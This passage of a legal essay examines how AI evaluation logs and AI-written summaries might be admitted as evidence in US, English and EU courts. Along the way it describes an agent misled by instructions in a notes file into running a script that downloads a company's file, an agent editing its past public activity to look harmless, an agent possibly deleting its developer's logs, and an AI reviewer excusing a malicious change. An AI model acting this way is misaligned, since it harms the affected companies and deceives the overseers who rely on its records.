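Notes made by human reviewers are ordinary hearsay, but notes from a routine daily check of transcripts could qualify as business records under Rule 803(6). A report written after an incident by someone expecting lawsuits is much less likely to qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crossing accident as a routine business record, because such statements were mainly useful for litigation and not for running a railway.

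Admissibility also depends on who offers the report. Under Rule 801, a party's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent uses them against it. Hugging Face could therefore use OpenAI's technical report against OpenAI much more easily than OpenAI could use it in its own defence. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is not OpenAI's statement, so the investigators would probably have to testify.

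Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert couldn't present an absent analyst's findings to the jury as the basis for an opinion if the analyst had made them as evidence for the prosecution. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such findings at all, though most appear not to allow it. In a prosecution, the person who reviewed the transcripts should therefore expect to testify.

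### AI-made summaries

A jury can't read 1,300 transcripts of several million tokens each. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, as long as the other side can examine the originals. The records must be admissible, and the summary must be accurate.

An analyst who writes "The agent ran the script in 12 of the 40 runs" is summarising the records, but adding "because the notes misled it" gives an opinion, which is subject to Rule 702 even if it is labelled a summary. AI analysts tend to mix summary with opinion, as the second reviewer in the METR investigation did when it suggested that other agents' approval made a malicious change less serious.

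If an expert relies on an AI summary, the court can examine whether that reliance was reasonable. The opposing party may also get to see how the expert used the AI. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over the prompts its expert had given an AI tool, because an expert's methods are open to discovery. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

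The same article describes a Texas case about a factory explosion in which an expert for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition. The history included a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault, though nobody can tell how much the prompts contributed. An investigator who asks an AI analyst to look for evidence that a developer was careful should expect the other side to cite that request.

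### The stalled Rule 707

The hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to an AI summary offered without an expert, and Rule 702's reliability standards cover witnesses. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers AI output today usually has to satisfy only the rules on relevance and authentication. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

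The rule is not in force. The committee published a draft on "machine-generated" evidence in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. In May it decided not to go ahead yet and prepared a new version limited to artificial intelligence. This version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require the party offering the evidence to give reasonable notice.

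In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years from taking effect. At the committee's meeting on October 15, panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

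Opponents say the rule would cause trouble without solving a real problem. The Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Trial lawyers worried that the first draft would burden familiar evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. As of January 2026, one witness had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

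But Furman reports that groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association say AI evidence is already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims can be true, because the witness searched only for generative AI, while the wider concern includes older tools such as facial recognition.

The new draft would make little difference to a command recorded in an evaluation log, because a person testifying about which command an agent issued would be an ordinary witness to a fact. It would cover an AI analyst's conclusion about why the agent issued the command. The draft's explanatory note is already useful to evaluators, because a judge deciding how far to trust an AI analyst could reasonably consider the points it raises. These include what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, whether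 people other than the developer have evaluated it, and whether someone has validated it in similar circumstances.

### When the log no longer exists

Civil Rule 37(e) applies when a party permanently loses an electronic record it should have preserved for litigation because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. A court can order measures to repair any harm to the other side. It can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume that the log was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party, only with proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

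The duty begins when a party reasonably expects litigation. A developer that routinely deleted a January transcript in March, before anyone knew of an incident, would probably not have breached this duty, though it might have breached a regulatory retention duty. Deleting the transcript after telling an affected company about a break-in would be much harder to defend. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* recommends deciding, before anyone asks for these logs, who owns them and how long to keep them. It also notes that a court doesn't have to order disclosure of every agent log, since relevance and proportionality still matter.

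A copy held by someone else can prevent sanctions, because Rule 37(e) doesn't apply if other discovery can replace the lost information. For example, a model provider's request records might replace a missing harness log.

An AI agent might also alter or delete evidence itself, which the rule's drafters probably didn't have in mind. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in the UK AISI incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. If an agent deleted its developer's logs, a court would have to decide whether the developer had failed to take reasonable steps by giving it that access. The developer could argue strongly that the agent's deletion doesn't prove the developer's intent.

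### One case under the US rules

Suppose the company in the invented trace sues the testers because their agent's restore script downloaded a file from the company's server. The testers argue that the agent ran the script only because it was following instructions in a notes file, and that it did not run the script in most runs. They offer as evidence the signed harness log, an AI analyst's summary of all 40 transcripts, and a set of new runs in a simulated environment.

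| Evidence | Likely objection | Foundation that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed harness log, to prove that the agent read the notes and then ran the script | The testers hold the signing key and could have rewritten the log | An engineer's certificate describing how the harness writes logs, and a match with the hash that an auditor has held since the run ended |
| AI analyst's summary, to prove that the script ran in 12 of 40 runs | The analyst may have miscounted, and nobody can cross-examine it | All 40 transcripts made available to the company, and a person who has checked the count and can testify |
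| Simulated re-runs, to prove that the notes caused the agent to run the script | The simulation differs from the original test, and the model may have recognised it | An expert who can show that the model version, settings, prompt and files were the same, and explain why the remaining differences don't matter |

The log should be admissible as evidence of the order of the agent's commands, but it can't prove how many files the script downloaded. If the company offered the same log against the testers, authentication would be easier, because the testers would struggle to dispute a record from their own system.

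The summary may be unnecessary if there are only 40 transcripts, because a person can check every run and give the count in court, and the AI's reliability then hardly matters. For thousands of transcripts, the testers would need an expert to describe how the AI analyst performed on transcripts that people had already checked. Checking a random sample of the runs in which the analyst found no script would also help.

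The re-runs are the hardest to admit. When a party offers an experiment as a reconstruction of an event, US courts generally require conditions substantially similar to the original. Suppose the expert ran the test 20 times with the instruction in the notes and 20 times without it. The agent ran the script 14 times with the instruction and once without. If the instruction made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about once in 50,000 such comparisons:

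`[C(20,1) × C(20,14) + C(20,0) × C(20,15)] / C(40,15) ≈ 0.00002`

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The company may object that the simulated server was unrealistic. That objection is weak against this claim, because the agent decided to run the script before anything contacted the server. It would be much stronger if the testers used the re-runs to argue that the agent would have stopped if it had noticed a real company. The company could still argue that the model could tell from other clues that it was in a simulation. If the expert can show that those clues were the same in both groups of runs, a judge would probably treat this as a question about the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility.

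The result would then be good evidence that the notes influenced the agent, but it still wouldn't excuse the testers, who chose those notes and left the network open.

### England and Wales after the Post Office cases

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. An evaluation log would therefore start with an advantage that it doesn't have in a US court. But if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked.

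The law used to be stricter, because section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, after the Law Commission, which reviews English law, had called it unnecessary. Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* notes that the commission relied heavily on a 1991 comment that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by incorrect data entry.

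The Post Office cases showed how dangerous that assumption can be. Between 1999 and 2015, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were prosecuted for theft or false accounting because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had tried and failed to get more of Horizon's records before the trial. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others.

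Over 100 appeals succeeded before the government introduced legislation in 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

The presumption was rebuttable throughout, but the defendants lacked the means to rebut it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. For evaluation logs, a defendant's access to that evidence would depend a lot on the harness. A defendant could check an Inspect log against UK AISI's published list of bug fixes, but would need a court to order disclosure of such a list if the log came from a developer's private harness.

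The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. According to the Expert Witness Institute, it wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. An evaluation log would contain both kinds, because the harness records the model's commands and a scorer generates the verdict that the model succeeded. A court could treat the two parts separately, but the harness's record of the commands can also be incomplete or wrong, so excluding all recorded evidence from the reform would leave a serious gap.

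Progress has been slow. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's complaint in the House of Lords in March 2026 that the government had put the review in the "too hard to deal with" category. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". In September the ministry still listed the review only as a closed call for evidence, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

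The Criminal Justice Act 2003 also limits the presumption. If a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. A log that names the wrong model because a tester typed the wrong name would fail this requirement, even if the software worked perfectly. In civil cases, English courts generally admit hearsay and focus on how much weight to give it.

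### Disclosure and presumed defects in the EU

The European Union has no common code of evidence, and courts in many member states can weigh evidence quite freely. A claimant's bigger difficulty is obtaining the log. The 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses this for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

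Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, which would help a claimant who receives a million-token transcript. The directive also makes some claims easier to prove.

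| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after such a request | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
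| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It might also avoid the presumption about withheld evidence by arguing that it never kept the log, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. The claimant could then rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, but would have to show without the log that a defect was likely.

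The directive wouldn't have helped the companies affected by the 2026 incidents, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for injury, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. OpenAI would also have a defence, because it never placed its internal research model on the market.

Logs from pre-release tests could still matter in later claims about products on sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence will be very hard to sustain if the manufacturer's own evaluation log records the same failure before release.
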